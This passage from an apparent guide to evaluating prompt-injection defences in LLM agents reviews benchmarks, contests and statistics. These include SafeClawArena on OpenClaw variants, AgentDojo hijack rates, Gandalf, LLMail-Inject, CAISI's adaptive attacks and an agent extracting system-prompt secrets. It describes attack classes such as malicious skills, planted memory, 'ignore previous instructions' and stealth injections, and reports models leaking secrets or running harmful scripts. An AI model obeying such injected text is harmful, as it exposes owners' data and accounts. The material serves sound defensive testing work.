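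Other details that should not matter can also change a result. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* credits a defence only if its effect is larger than a margin that allows for them. Across 18 agent-defence pairings, each run with two seeds, the margin ranged from 3.2 to 25.8 percentage points, and only five effects exceeded it. A 5-point improvement may therefore be too small to interpret. One prompt defence, which puts markers around untrusted text, had opposite effects on two agents.

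The tester can report a range for each rate with a Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n trials, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For the shop's 12 successes in 100 attacks, the range is 7.0% to 19.8%. For the vulnerable mode's 60 in 100, it is 50.2% to 69.1%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and rates near zero. If no attack succeeds, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the tester could be certain.

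If the true success rate of attacks is r, the chance that 100 independent attacks all fail is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. At r = 3%, this is about 0.048, so a defence that lets through 3% of attacks will get a perfect score in roughly one test out of 21. The chance is exactly 5% when r = 2.95%, so after no successes in 100 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, so lowering the limit to 0.3% would take around 1,000 trials with no successes.

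The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7%, because it allows for error in both directions. Li and colleagues use it for a small test in which attackers revised their attacks in response to PACE. The attacks succeeded against none of 30 targets, compared with 21 of 30 without a defence, and the upper limit on the success rate with PACE is 11.4%. The same caution applies when a defence blocks no ordinary tasks. Jing's gate denied none of 54, but its true denial rate could still be as high as about 5%.

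### Five wordings of one attack

These formulas assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one attack doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Paraphrases of one attack break this assumption because they share a goal and usually a strategy, so a defence that stops one will often stop the rest. A hundred paraphrases of a single attack may give a good estimate of how often that attack works, but they are poor evidence about other attacks.

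Maiorano compared the block rates for originals and paraphrases with Fisher's exact test, which treats every request as independent. For prompt leaks, 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 paraphrases were blocked, giving a p-value of 0.02. But the paraphrases come from the same eight templates as the originals. Two templates changed from blocked to unblocked and none changed the other way, so McNemar's test by template gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. For jailbreaks, the filter blocked only four originals, so at most four templates could lose their protection. The lowest possible p-value by template is therefore 0.125, compared with the 0.04 Maiorano reports.

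The paraphrases probably weakened the filter, because it looks for particular words and Maiorano told Gemini to avoid them. This is an inference from how the filter works, and the experiment has too few blocked templates to confirm it on its own.

Statisticians estimate how much information related trials contain with a formula for the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number of versions of each attack, and ρ (rho) measures how closely the versions' outcomes agree. Suppose the shop's builder writes 20 attacks and five versions of each. She has the equivalent of 100 independent trials if the versions' outcomes are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only 20 if they always agree (ρ = 1). If none of the 100 trials succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3% when ρ is 0 and 14% when ρ is 1. She can't estimate ρ when every result is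 the same, so the cautious choice is to count only the 20 original attacks.

When some attacks do succeed, she can estimate an interval for the success rate by resampling whole attacks. A program picks 20 attacks at random from her list, allowing repeats, and calculates the success rate across all five versions of each. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Li and colleagues specify this kind of resampling for attacks that share a task.

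Repeated runs of one prompt are correlated in the same way. With 1,000 runs available for each mode and a ρ of 0.5, running 100 different attacks ten times each gives about as much information as 182 independent trials, while running 20 attacks 50 times each gives about as much as 39. The builder learns more from writing new attacks than from rerunning old ones, but she still needs a few repeats of each to see how much the model's answers vary.

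## When hardening moves a weakness or makes it worse

Suppose the shop's builder hardens the assistant by adding an audit log that records every tool call in full, so staff can investigate suspicious refunds. If the assistant can read the log, a customer may be able to get other people's addresses from it, which nobody could do before the log existed. The builder will discover this only if she also runs attacks unrelated to refunds.

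SafeClawArena, a benchmark published in June 2026, found changes like this when its developers compared an agent with two hardened relatives.

### Three platforms and 406 attacks

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs continuously and can use its owner's files, passwords and online accounts. Its gateway is the central program that connects the model to tools and outside services. Owners extend the agent with skills, which are files of instructions for the model, sometimes accompanied by a script or a plugin (code that the gateway loads into itself).

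NemoClaw is NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw under restrictions. SeClaw is a streamlined variant of OpenClaw with added defences. SaFo Lab's *SeClaw* lists ten, including a scan of the agent's memory files and a guard model that cleans suspicious tool results.

SafeClawArena's 406 attack tasks fall into four groups:

| Group | Tasks | How the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | An installed skill contains harmful instructions or code |
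| Persistent state | 60 | Text or settings saved in one conversation affect a later one |
| Data flow | 146 | A password leaks through a message, tool call, log or other output |
| Indirect injection | 100 | A document the user asks about changes what the agent does |

Each task runs in a fresh container. The software first plants canary passwords and API keys, along with the hostile skill or document. It then sends the user's harmless request and collects nine kinds of output, including replies, memory, logs and calls to simulated Google office services. Ordinary code searches these outputs for the canaries or checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In some persistent-state tasks, the software restarts the gateway and begins a second conversation to see whether the planted text still has an effect.

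The developers ran every task on all 15 combinations of the three platforms and five models. The platforms differ in their code and features as well as their defences, so they are not one application with its defences turned on or off. SeClaw, for example, can't load plugins that come with skills, accepts fewer configuration settings and connects to the test software differently.

*SafeClawBench*, an edition listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, has 436 tasks and slightly different rates, so figures from the two editions are not interchangeable.

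### The benefit depends on the model

Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. The average for SeClaw combines two very large improvements with three small ones:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
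| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest rate on OpenClaw and nearly the lowest on SeClaw. Somebody relying on the OpenClaw results would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does 28 points worse than GPT-5.4 on SeClaw.

A platform defence may add nothing because the model already refuses the attack. In one task, a skill contains a false claim that an earlier security audit authorised the agent to display passwords. On OpenClaw, Opus identified this as a trick and refused, while GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash complied. A platform defence against that skill would help the other two models but not Opus.

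On NemoClaw, however, Opus ran a harmful script bundled with a skill in 16 of 20 tasks, compared with 8 of 20 for GPT-5.4. The developers attribute this to Opus following instructions more faithfully, since the user had asked it to run the script. In *ClawSafety*, a set of 120 attack scenarios, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that testing a model in an isolated chat misses the effect of the agent software around it.

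### What changed behind Opus's total

Opus's total barely moved between OpenClaw and SeClaw, but the rate fell in one attack group and rose in the other three. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

| Group | Tasks | OpenClaw | SeClaw | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 54 (54.0%) | 18 (18.0%) | −36 |
| Persistent state | 60 | 6 (10.0%) | 19 (31.7%) | +13 |
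| Data flow | 146 | 12 (8.2%) | 25 (17.1%) | +13 |
| Indirect injection | 100 | 17 (17.0%) | 23 (23.0%) | +6 |
| Total | 406 | 89 (21.9%) | 85 (20.9%) | −4 |

The developers attribute the small change to Opus already being near a security floor. That doesn't fit the table, where 36 fewer attacks succeeded in one group and 32 more succeeded in the others.

Twenty of the 36 are attacks through plugins. They succeed every time on OpenClaw and never on SeClaw, whichever model is running. Without these 20 tasks, the attack success rate against Opus rises from 17.9% on OpenClaw to 22.0% on SeClaw, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro it rises from 47.7% to 52.3%. Against GPT-5.4 it still falls, from 68.1% to 23.1%.

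The increase in successful persistent-state attacks is probably real. The 95% Wilson intervals, 4.7% to 20.1% for OpenClaw and 21.3% to 44.2% for SeClaw, don't overlap, although the tasks are similar, so the evidence is weaker than 60 independent trials would provide. Six of the 60 attacks can't succeed on SeClaw because they change settings it doesn't have, so the true increase is larger than the measured one. The difference of six indirect injections in 100 could easily be due to chance.

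Whether SeClaw improved data-flow security depends on the measure. SafeClawArena also scores each task from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully secure, and in this group it lowers the score according to the importance of each leaked secret. By this measure SeClaw made Opus much safer, raising its average from 0.67 on OpenClaw to 0.94, even though the number of successful attacks doubled. The 12 successful attacks on OpenClaw can account for at most 0.08 of the 0.33 lost there, so most of the loss must come from leaks in tasks that didn't count as successful attacks. For persistent state, both measures got worse on SeClaw, with the score falling from 0.94 to 0.85.

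### Removed features and new routes

SafeClawArena proposes several mechanisms for these changes but leaves testing them by ablation to future work. Some of the explanations are still much better supported than others.

The plugin explanation is the strongest. A malicious plugin runs inside the gateway as soon as the gateway starts, before the model has received any text, so no model can refuse it. SeClaw has no loader for plugins bundled with skills, so the code never runs. The results match this exactly, since for every model the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the loader and 0% without it. However, SeClaw's users also can't install harmless plugins this way. The same applies to the six missing configuration settings, which neither an attacker nor the owner can change.

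The developers also suggest that structured tools created a new way for secrets to leak. On OpenClaw, an agent writes notifications as free text, which may include a password or mask it. SeClaw gives the agent a notification tool with a separate field for the message body. According to the developers, GPT-5.4 improved because SeClaw removed the free text in which it had been leaking secrets, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been masking secrets in free text, put the real values in the message field.

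This explanation is plausible for data-flow attacks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 32.2% to 41.1%. But a message field only requires some text, and a model could write "password hidden" in it. The developers also use the explanation for Gemini's increase in indirect injections, from 58% to 71%. Most of those tasks check whether a document changed the agent's decision or action, such as making it delete the wrong file, and a field that exposes passwords can hardly explain such changes. Running SeClaw twice with the same model and changing only the notification tool would test the explanation.

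A third mechanism resembles the shop's audit log. OpenClaw masks passwords on the screen but records them unmasked in its log, and an agent that later reads the log can repeat them. SeClaw keeps a fuller record of each task. In the ten tasks that use this route, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 on SeClaw, worse than on the other two platforms, while Opus scored 0.91. The developers infer that the fuller record exposed more secrets and that Opus removed them before replying. They could check this by shortening the record and repeating the ten tasks.

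The most important displaced weakness in the Opus results is that persistent-state attacks tripled. The cause is unknown, and none of these mechanisms clearly explains the increase.

### Defences that ran but stopped little

The developers matched seven of SeClaw's defences with the attacks each should stop, then compared those attacks on OpenClaw and SeClaw:

| Defence in SeClaw | Attacks it should stop | Average change (points) |
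|---|---|---|
| Scan of a skill's code | Plugins and bundled scripts | −66 |
| Limits on what a skill may do | Harmful instructions in skills | −28 |
| Separate contexts | Secrets carried over from another task or agent | −14 |
| Leak detection | All data-flow attacks | −12 |
| Check that actions follow from the user's request | All indirect injections | −9 |
| Guard model that cleans input | Three of the five kinds of indirect injection | −6 |
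| Memory audit and rollback | Text planted in memory | −1 |

These are differences between whole platforms, sorted by attack, so they don't measure what each defence contributes. The first row, for example, shows an average fall of 66 points across two kinds of attack with 20 tasks each. Plugin attacks fell by 100 points because of the missing loader, so attacks through bundled scripts must have fallen by about 32 points, and even that fall may not be due to the scan.

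The developers conclude from the last two rows that the guard model and the memory audit run but don't intercept the attacks they were designed for. The memory attacks are hard to detect because in some of them the planted text looks like an ordinary preference for complete configuration listings, and in others the user asks the agent to save its findings, which include a password.

But the average of −1 comes from large changes in both directions. With GPT-5.4, successful persistent-state attacks fell from 46 to 18. Only ten tasks in that group involve settings, so at least 18 of the 28 prevented attacks must have targeted memory. With Opus and both Gemini models, more persistent-state attacks succeeded on SeClaw. Perhaps the memory audit helped GPT-5.4 while some other part of SeClaw harmed the rest, or perhaps the audit did nothing and another change helped GPT-5.4. Running each model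 on SeClaw without the audit would distinguish these possibilities.

NemoClaw's small effect in SafeClawArena may understate the protection it provides in practice. The benchmark's developers treat it as OpenClaw with the gateway and the agent's tools running under separate user accounts, and conclude that this kind of separation contributes little. However, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes a block on all outbound connections that the owner hasn't approved. This block might prevent a real leak, but SafeClawArena's imitation of Google's services doesn't test it, because the agent's calls are written to a local file and no outbound connection is made.

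The 51.7% applies to the March 2026 version of NemoClaw, and that guide describes a later one. The product keeps changing, and NVIDIA calls it alpha software that is not for production use. More recent documentation, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, describes a fifth layer of protection and mentions memory scanning.

### Six defences that raised the hijack rate

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) added defences to the same agent one at a time, which is closer to a proper ablation. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks, combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four types of attack into 576 cases. The "direct" attack puts an instruction in a tool result. The second tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, the third hides the instruction in content such as a transaction note, and the "stealth" attack disguises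 the instruction to get past filters.

Nine open models from the Qwen, Llama, GLM, Gemma and Mistral families faced these attacks without a defence. The hijack rate, the share of cases in which the agent called the attacker's chosen tool, ranged from 81.94% to 100%. Zhu's team then reported results for six defences on three of the models:

| Defence | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-3-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
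| None | 97.40% | 81.94% | 99.65% |
| Warning in the prompt | 99.65% | 86.28% | 99.65% |
| Spotlighting (marking or transforming outside text) | 98.78% | 88.72% | 99.65% |
| Keyword filter | 98.44% | 86.46% | 99.83% |
| Sandwich (repeating the user's request after outside text) | 99.31% | 82.99% | 99.83% |
| Second model as judge | 100% | 83.85% | 99.13% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 99.83% | 86.81% | 99.65% |

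All six defences increased the hijack rate on both Qwen models. But Qwen-2.5-14B was hijacked in 561 of 576 cases without any defence, so a defence could add at most 15 more. On Mistral, no defence changed the total by more than three cases. The results for Qwen-2.5-14B and Mistral are good evidence that the defences failed, but only weak evidence that they did harm, because almost every attack already succeeded without them.

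Qwen-3-14B had more room to get worse. Spotlighting increased its hijackings from 472 to 511. That increase is probably too large to be chance, although the 576 cases are not independent because they reuse the same 16 tasks and nine goals. The sandwich defence alone added only six hijackings, but it moved the weakness between types of attack. Stealth attacks caused seven fewer hijackings and direct attacks one fewer, while "ignore" attacks caused six more and hidden notes eight more.

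Zhu and colleagues suggest that defences distract the agent and make it more susceptible, but they didn't test this. A simple check would be to add neutral text of the same length and see whether hijackings still increase. They also don't report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with each defence.

A hardened prompt worked well in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), where a model reports the answer of a separate reasoning program. It reduced the average injection success rate from 0.61 to 0.14, though the protection again depended strongly on the model. A builder should therefore repeat the comparison after changing the defence or the model.

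### Reporting the attack, the model and the lost function

Results by attack class show where the remaining risk is. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested another variant, QClaw, with 205 attacks, of which 113 succeeded (55.1%). The success rate was 80% for attacks that send data out and 13.3% for destructive ones, so the overall rate is a poor guide for an owner concerned mainly with data theft or deleted files.

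The classes should include routes that the hardened mode creates. *ASPI* (2026) found that asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, though seemingly cautious, gives injected text another way in. Two defences reduced these attacks without eliminating them, and which one worked better depended on the model. In one version of the test, 27.0% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt guard and 23.9% with a tool filter. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.3% succeeded with the guard and 19.3% with the filter.

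How much a defence reduces task success also varies by model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a defence called CaMeL on a Llama model and GPT-4o mini. On both models, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, at 2.5% on Llama and 5% on GPT-4o mini. Task success under attack fell by 10 points on Llama (from 35% to 25%) and by 37.5 points on GPT-4o mini (from 70% to 32.5%).

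A defence may reduce ordinary-task success most when the model already resists most attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time with no defence. The PIGuard filter reduced this to zero, but ordinary-task success fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Results should also include running costs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a defence that needed about 15 times as many model calls and lowered task success under attack in AgentDojo's Slack environment from 47.5% to 20.8%.

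A defence can block an attack and still stop the application from doing its task. If a customer asks the shop assistant to translate a review that contains an injection, the assistant should translate the whole review, including the injection, without obeying it. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) looked at cases where an undefended model had obeyed the injected text. With a defence called SecAlign, the model processed the text properly in 54.0% of these cases and ignored it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 26.8% and 60.3%. An attack success rate would count both outcomes as successful defence.

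For the shop assistant, the builder can make one table per model, with a row for each class of attack showing how many attacks stopped working and how many started working. A separate row lists the attacks she blocked by removing a feature, along with the ordinary tasks the assistant can no longer do as a result. For example, turning off document search stops every attack that relies on a poisoned review, but it also prevents the assistant from answering customers' questions about the returns policy.

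## Testing the hardened mode against attackers who adapt

The shop's builder wrote 100 attacks and ran each one unchanged against both modes. A fixed attack set like this can make the hardened mode look safer than it is, because someone who writes attacks for the vulnerable mode stops revising them once they work there and never has to get one past the input filter. A real attacker who is refused will change the message and try again.

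In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected successful attacks from a public contest and replayed 2,679 of them against every model in it. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, 0% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks probably transfer unevenly between two modes of one application too, so attackers should be able to work on the hardened mode directly. Dziemian and colleagues also cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past published defences that had reported no successful attacks.

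### The test procedure

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. To test with adaptive attacks, the builder takes five steps.

1. Write down what the attacker knows and what he controls.
2. Fix a budget of attempts, the same for each mode.
3. Let the attacker see some feedback after each attempt and revise the attack.
4. Run the finished attack on fresh tasks that he has never seen.
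5. Report how success grows with the number of attempts.

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the first step clearly for their own defence. Their attacker can put any text into the web pages, files and tool results that an agent reads. He knows the agent's tools and can watch its public output and tool calls, but he can't change the system prompt or the model. The shop's attacker might be able to post reviews and chat as a customer, but not use staff accounts. The safest assumption is that he knows how the filter works, because otherwise the result holds only until somebody leaks the details.

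The assumptions can also favor the attacker too much. In the contest that Dziemian's team studied, participants saw the whole conversation leading up to their injection and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. Few real attackers know this much, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The budget should include every message sent to the target, even those the attacker discards. Contestants could try an attack privately before submitting it for scoring, so their 8,648 successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions but only 3.2% of the 271,588 tries. The builder should also record how many people took part and how long they spent.

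A stranger attacking the shop might see only the chat reply, whereas a tester might also learn whether the filter or the payment service stopped the attack. Testers with more feedback will usually find a weakness sooner, so the test report has to include what feedback they received.

The fresh tasks also show whether an attack depends on the exact wording of one customer's question, which can happen after 50 revisions. If the attack still works when other customers ask other questions, the attacker has found a weakness in the assistant rather than in one test case.

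### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The evaluation used held-back tasks to test an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. This model had resisted the benchmark's existing attacks better than most models.

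CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop new attacks, then ran them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. If CAISI picked the strongest attacks by their scores on the remaining office tasks, both rates are a little too high, but that could hardly explain the 70-point gap.

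A more recent evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of tasks and measured it on another. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and charted the success rate of the best attack after each attempt. It repeated the search five times because a single search might be lucky. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed US models. This ranking is tentative because the search covered only one attacker goal and one delivery method. Even so, the public attacks gave no indication of how many tailored attempts GLM-5.2 would withstand.

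### What retries add

Suppose an attack has a probability p of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 299 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection if attempts are free and nobody is monitoring them.

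CAISI measured how retries affected attackers' success at five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when attackers had 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate for 25 attempts would be almost 100%.

The formula fails here because 57% is an average over goals of very different difficulty. In a hypothetical set of five goals, if four each had a 71% chance of success per attempt and the fifth always failed, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, because retries would make success nearly certain for the first four but wouldn't help with the fifth. CAISI's actual rates varied more than these. A tester should apply the formula to each goal and task separately, then average the results.

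The shop's 12% has the same ambiguity. If each attack has a 12% chance on every attempt, ten attempts give it a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If 12 of the attacks always work and the other 88 never do, retrying does not raise the success rate. The builder can find out which case applies by running each attack several times.

Attempts can also depend on each other in other ways. A filter with fixed rules that rejects a message once will reject it every time, so resending it is useless. The shop might also lock an account after several refusals. But an attacker who learns from his failures may have a better chance on attempt 50 than on the first, and an estimate based on his first attempts would then be too low.

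### Public contests with graded defences

The security company Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, report on a version that ran for about five weeks in late 2024, when 15,448 users sent 279,675 prompts. It had six levels:

| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A short instruction in the system prompt to protect the password |
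| C1 | B, plus a check for certain words in the message or reply |
| C2 | B, plus a second call to the model to judge the exchange |
| C3 | A long, detailed system prompt |
| D | The word check, second call and long prompt together |

Players met the three C levels in random order, so practice did not consistently favour one of them. The game also randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three chatbots: a general assistant, a summariser, or one that discusses a single topic. Everyone who reached level D had beaten all three C levels, but only 2.9% beat D on the general chatbot, 6.3% on the summariser and 6.4% on the single-topic chatbot. Combining the defences clearly helped, even against players who had beaten similar defences separately. The results can't be used to rank the individual defences, because Lakera's team put more work into the long prompt than into the second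 call.

Pfister's team also argues that narrower applications are easier to defend. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels on the general chatbot, 1.12 on the single-topic one and 1.01 on the summariser. At level D, however, players beat the general chatbot least often, perhaps because only the better players reached that level in the two narrower applications.

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which tested indirect injection, 839 participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send a message without its user's permission (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Participants knew in general terms how the defences worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the sending tool. After each submission, they learned whether the email had reached the model, whether a defence had detected it, and whether the tool call was correct.

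Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the main phase passed every stage. But teams could try as often as they liked, and many eventually succeeded. The second column below covers GPT-4o-mini in a scenario where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email. The third is an average over all scenarios, and the last comes from a later test on real company emails.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | False alarms on 1,000 ordinary emails |
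|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 52.9% | Not given | Not given |
| TaskTracker (looks for changes in the model's internal activity) | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% or 5.7%, depending on version |
| Second model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | Not given | 10.0% |

The average numbers of attempts leave out every team that gave up, so they make the defences look easier to beat than they were. The number of attempts also varied widely. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 89, the same as the average. Some combinations of team and scenario must therefore have been much harder than others.

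Microsoft then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase. No team got past the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the system prompt and several other things at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which change helped. The attacks had also become harder to detect. The original classifier caught 60.4% of the first-phase attacks that triggered the tool, but only 42.5% of those from the second phase.

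The contest studied by Dziemian's team shows the same gap between one attempt and many. Its 464 participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). For most of the contest, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests like this especially for models that already resist known attacks. The organisers have kept running it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

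### The cost to legitimate users

In LLMail-Inject, the full combination of defences was the hardest to beat and raised the most false alarms, flagging one ordinary email in ten. Abdelnabi's team considers that too many for a deployed system without further adjustment. The text classifier flagged no ordinary emails but was the easiest defence to get past.

A defence can make an application worse without refusing any requests. Pfister's team sent 1,000 everyday requests to the Gandalf chatbots and found that the long system prompt made answers shorter and changed their content. The builder of the shop assistant would have to compare answers as well as count wrongful refusals, because the count would miss this loss. The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which requests are sent. The researchers wrote a second set of 60 legitimate requests to resemble attacks, and most defences blocked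 a very different share of these than of the everyday requests.

Developers can also end a session after repeated warnings. Pfister and colleagues estimate that cutting users off after three flagged messages would stop 75% of the attacks that had escaped all the separate defences. This would also cut off some legitimate users, particularly in long conversations. The shop's hardened mode wrongly refuses 13% of ordinary requests. If those refusals were independent, about half of honest customers who sent 20 messages would reach three refusals and lose their session.

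The Vault contest of March 2026 was an extreme case of this trade-off. In *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*, Uchibeke reports that 1,149 players made 4,524 attempts to get AI banking agents to transfer money. The figures come from the organiser, APort, which makes the software that protected the fifth level.

| Level | Main restriction | Attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
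| 1 | Instructions in the prompt | 788 | 74.6% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients | 916 | 15.4% |
| 3 | One approved recipient | 572 | 18.0% |
| 4 | An audit code | 1,371 | 87.2% |
| 5 | No permitted actions | 877 | 0% |

Uchibeke concludes that instructions in a prompt fail and that enforcement outside the model holds, but Level 5 supports a much narrower claim. Its agent had no permission to transfer money to anybody, so the software only had to reject every transfer request, even an honest customer's. The result shows that players couldn't talk their way around the ban, but it doesn't show that the software can separate legitimate transfers from illegitimate ones. Level 4 did allow some transfers, and players usually managed to meet its conditions. A better fifth level would have permitted one legitimate payment and counted how often it went through.

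### An AI agent as the attacker

A builder without hundreds of volunteers can use an AI agent to write and revise the attacks. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) did this in a project called Nevan, described in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then tried to extract the code, while a researcher steered the agent through a chat. The software hid the code from the attacking agent and recorded a success only if a model's reply contained the exact code.

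The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. The researchers had discarded 17 others, and 50 were still pending when they reported their results. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues don't count a pending model as secure, because it may leak under an attack nobody has tried yet. They also caution that a success shows only that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once. The model might not do so regularly, and it might not reveal a customer's address as readily as a meaningless code.

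The 82% also can't be used as an attack success rate, because it counts each model once, whether the model leaks on the first message or after a long conversation. The researchers also didn't compare vulnerable and hardened versions of an application. The shop's builder could do this by giving the same attacking agent 200 attempts against each mode and using the logs to compare how many attempts it needed to succeed.

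A poor attacker makes any defence look good. Abdelnabi's team had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a summary of techniques that had worked in LLMail-Inject, without feedback or revision. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2, and the researchers warn that neither figure measures how vulnerable the model could be to a persistent attacker. The builder can check her attacking agent by running it against the vulnerable mode first. If it can't exploit weaknesses that she put there deliberately, its failure against the hardened mode is very little evidence that the defences work.

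### Reporting fixed and adaptive results together

A drawback of adaptive testing is that the result depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Dziemian's team found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the contest's results. If the shop hires better testers next year, the attack success rate may rise without any change to the assistant.

Fixed attacks don't have this problem. The builder can replay them overnight after every change to the code, and if attack success jumps from 12% to 30% after she edits the system prompt, the edit is the first thing to check. Fixed attacks can also reveal weaknesses that easier tests miss. When Abdelnabi's team replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 32% succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks. But a fixed set becomes less informative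 once developers start adjusting their defences to pass it, so the builder should keep some attacks hidden from them.

She can publish both kinds of result in one table. Suppose she recruits 40 testers, assigns 20 at random to each mode and gives each tester 200 attempts to get a forbidden refund. Nobody attacks both modes, so what testers learn in one can't help them in the other. All the numbers are invented.

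| Test | Vulnerable mode | Hardened mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, 100 attacks run once | 60% | 12% |
| Testers who succeeded on the first attempt | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Testers who succeeded within 10 attempts | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Testers who succeeded within 200 attempts | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Successful testers' final attacks, run on fresh tasks | 71% | 38% |

The table shows that most testers eventually got past the hardened mode, although it stopped nearly nine in ten attacks in the fixed set. They needed many more attempts than in the vulnerable mode, a delay that is much more useful if staff watch the logs for repeated refusals and step in. With only 20 testers, the 13 successes (65%) have a 95% Wilson interval of 43% to 82%, so a small change in the next round would be weak evidence of a real difference.

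Below the table, she should state the testers' experience, what they knew, what feedback they received and which version of the assistant they attacked. After correcting the weaknesses they found, she can add their successful attacks to the fixed set, give the new set its own version number, and rerun it on both modes before comparing the results with later ones.

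## What a testbed result says about a real deployment

In the shop's invented results, 12 of 100 fixed attacks succeeded in the hardened mode. The test does not support the conclusion that the live shop has a 12% risk of compromise, or that the same defences would protect the company's booking assistant, though a manager may draw either conclusion from the figure.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

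| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This attack can work | One success, with a record that lets somebody else repeat it |
| This defence reduced these attacks here | The same attacks on the same application with the defence on and off, and enough runs to rule out chance |
| This defence will help in another application | Comparisons in several applications with different tasks, tools and models |
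| This deployment has a given risk of compromise | How often people attack the live system, what they try, how often it works and how often somebody stops it in time |

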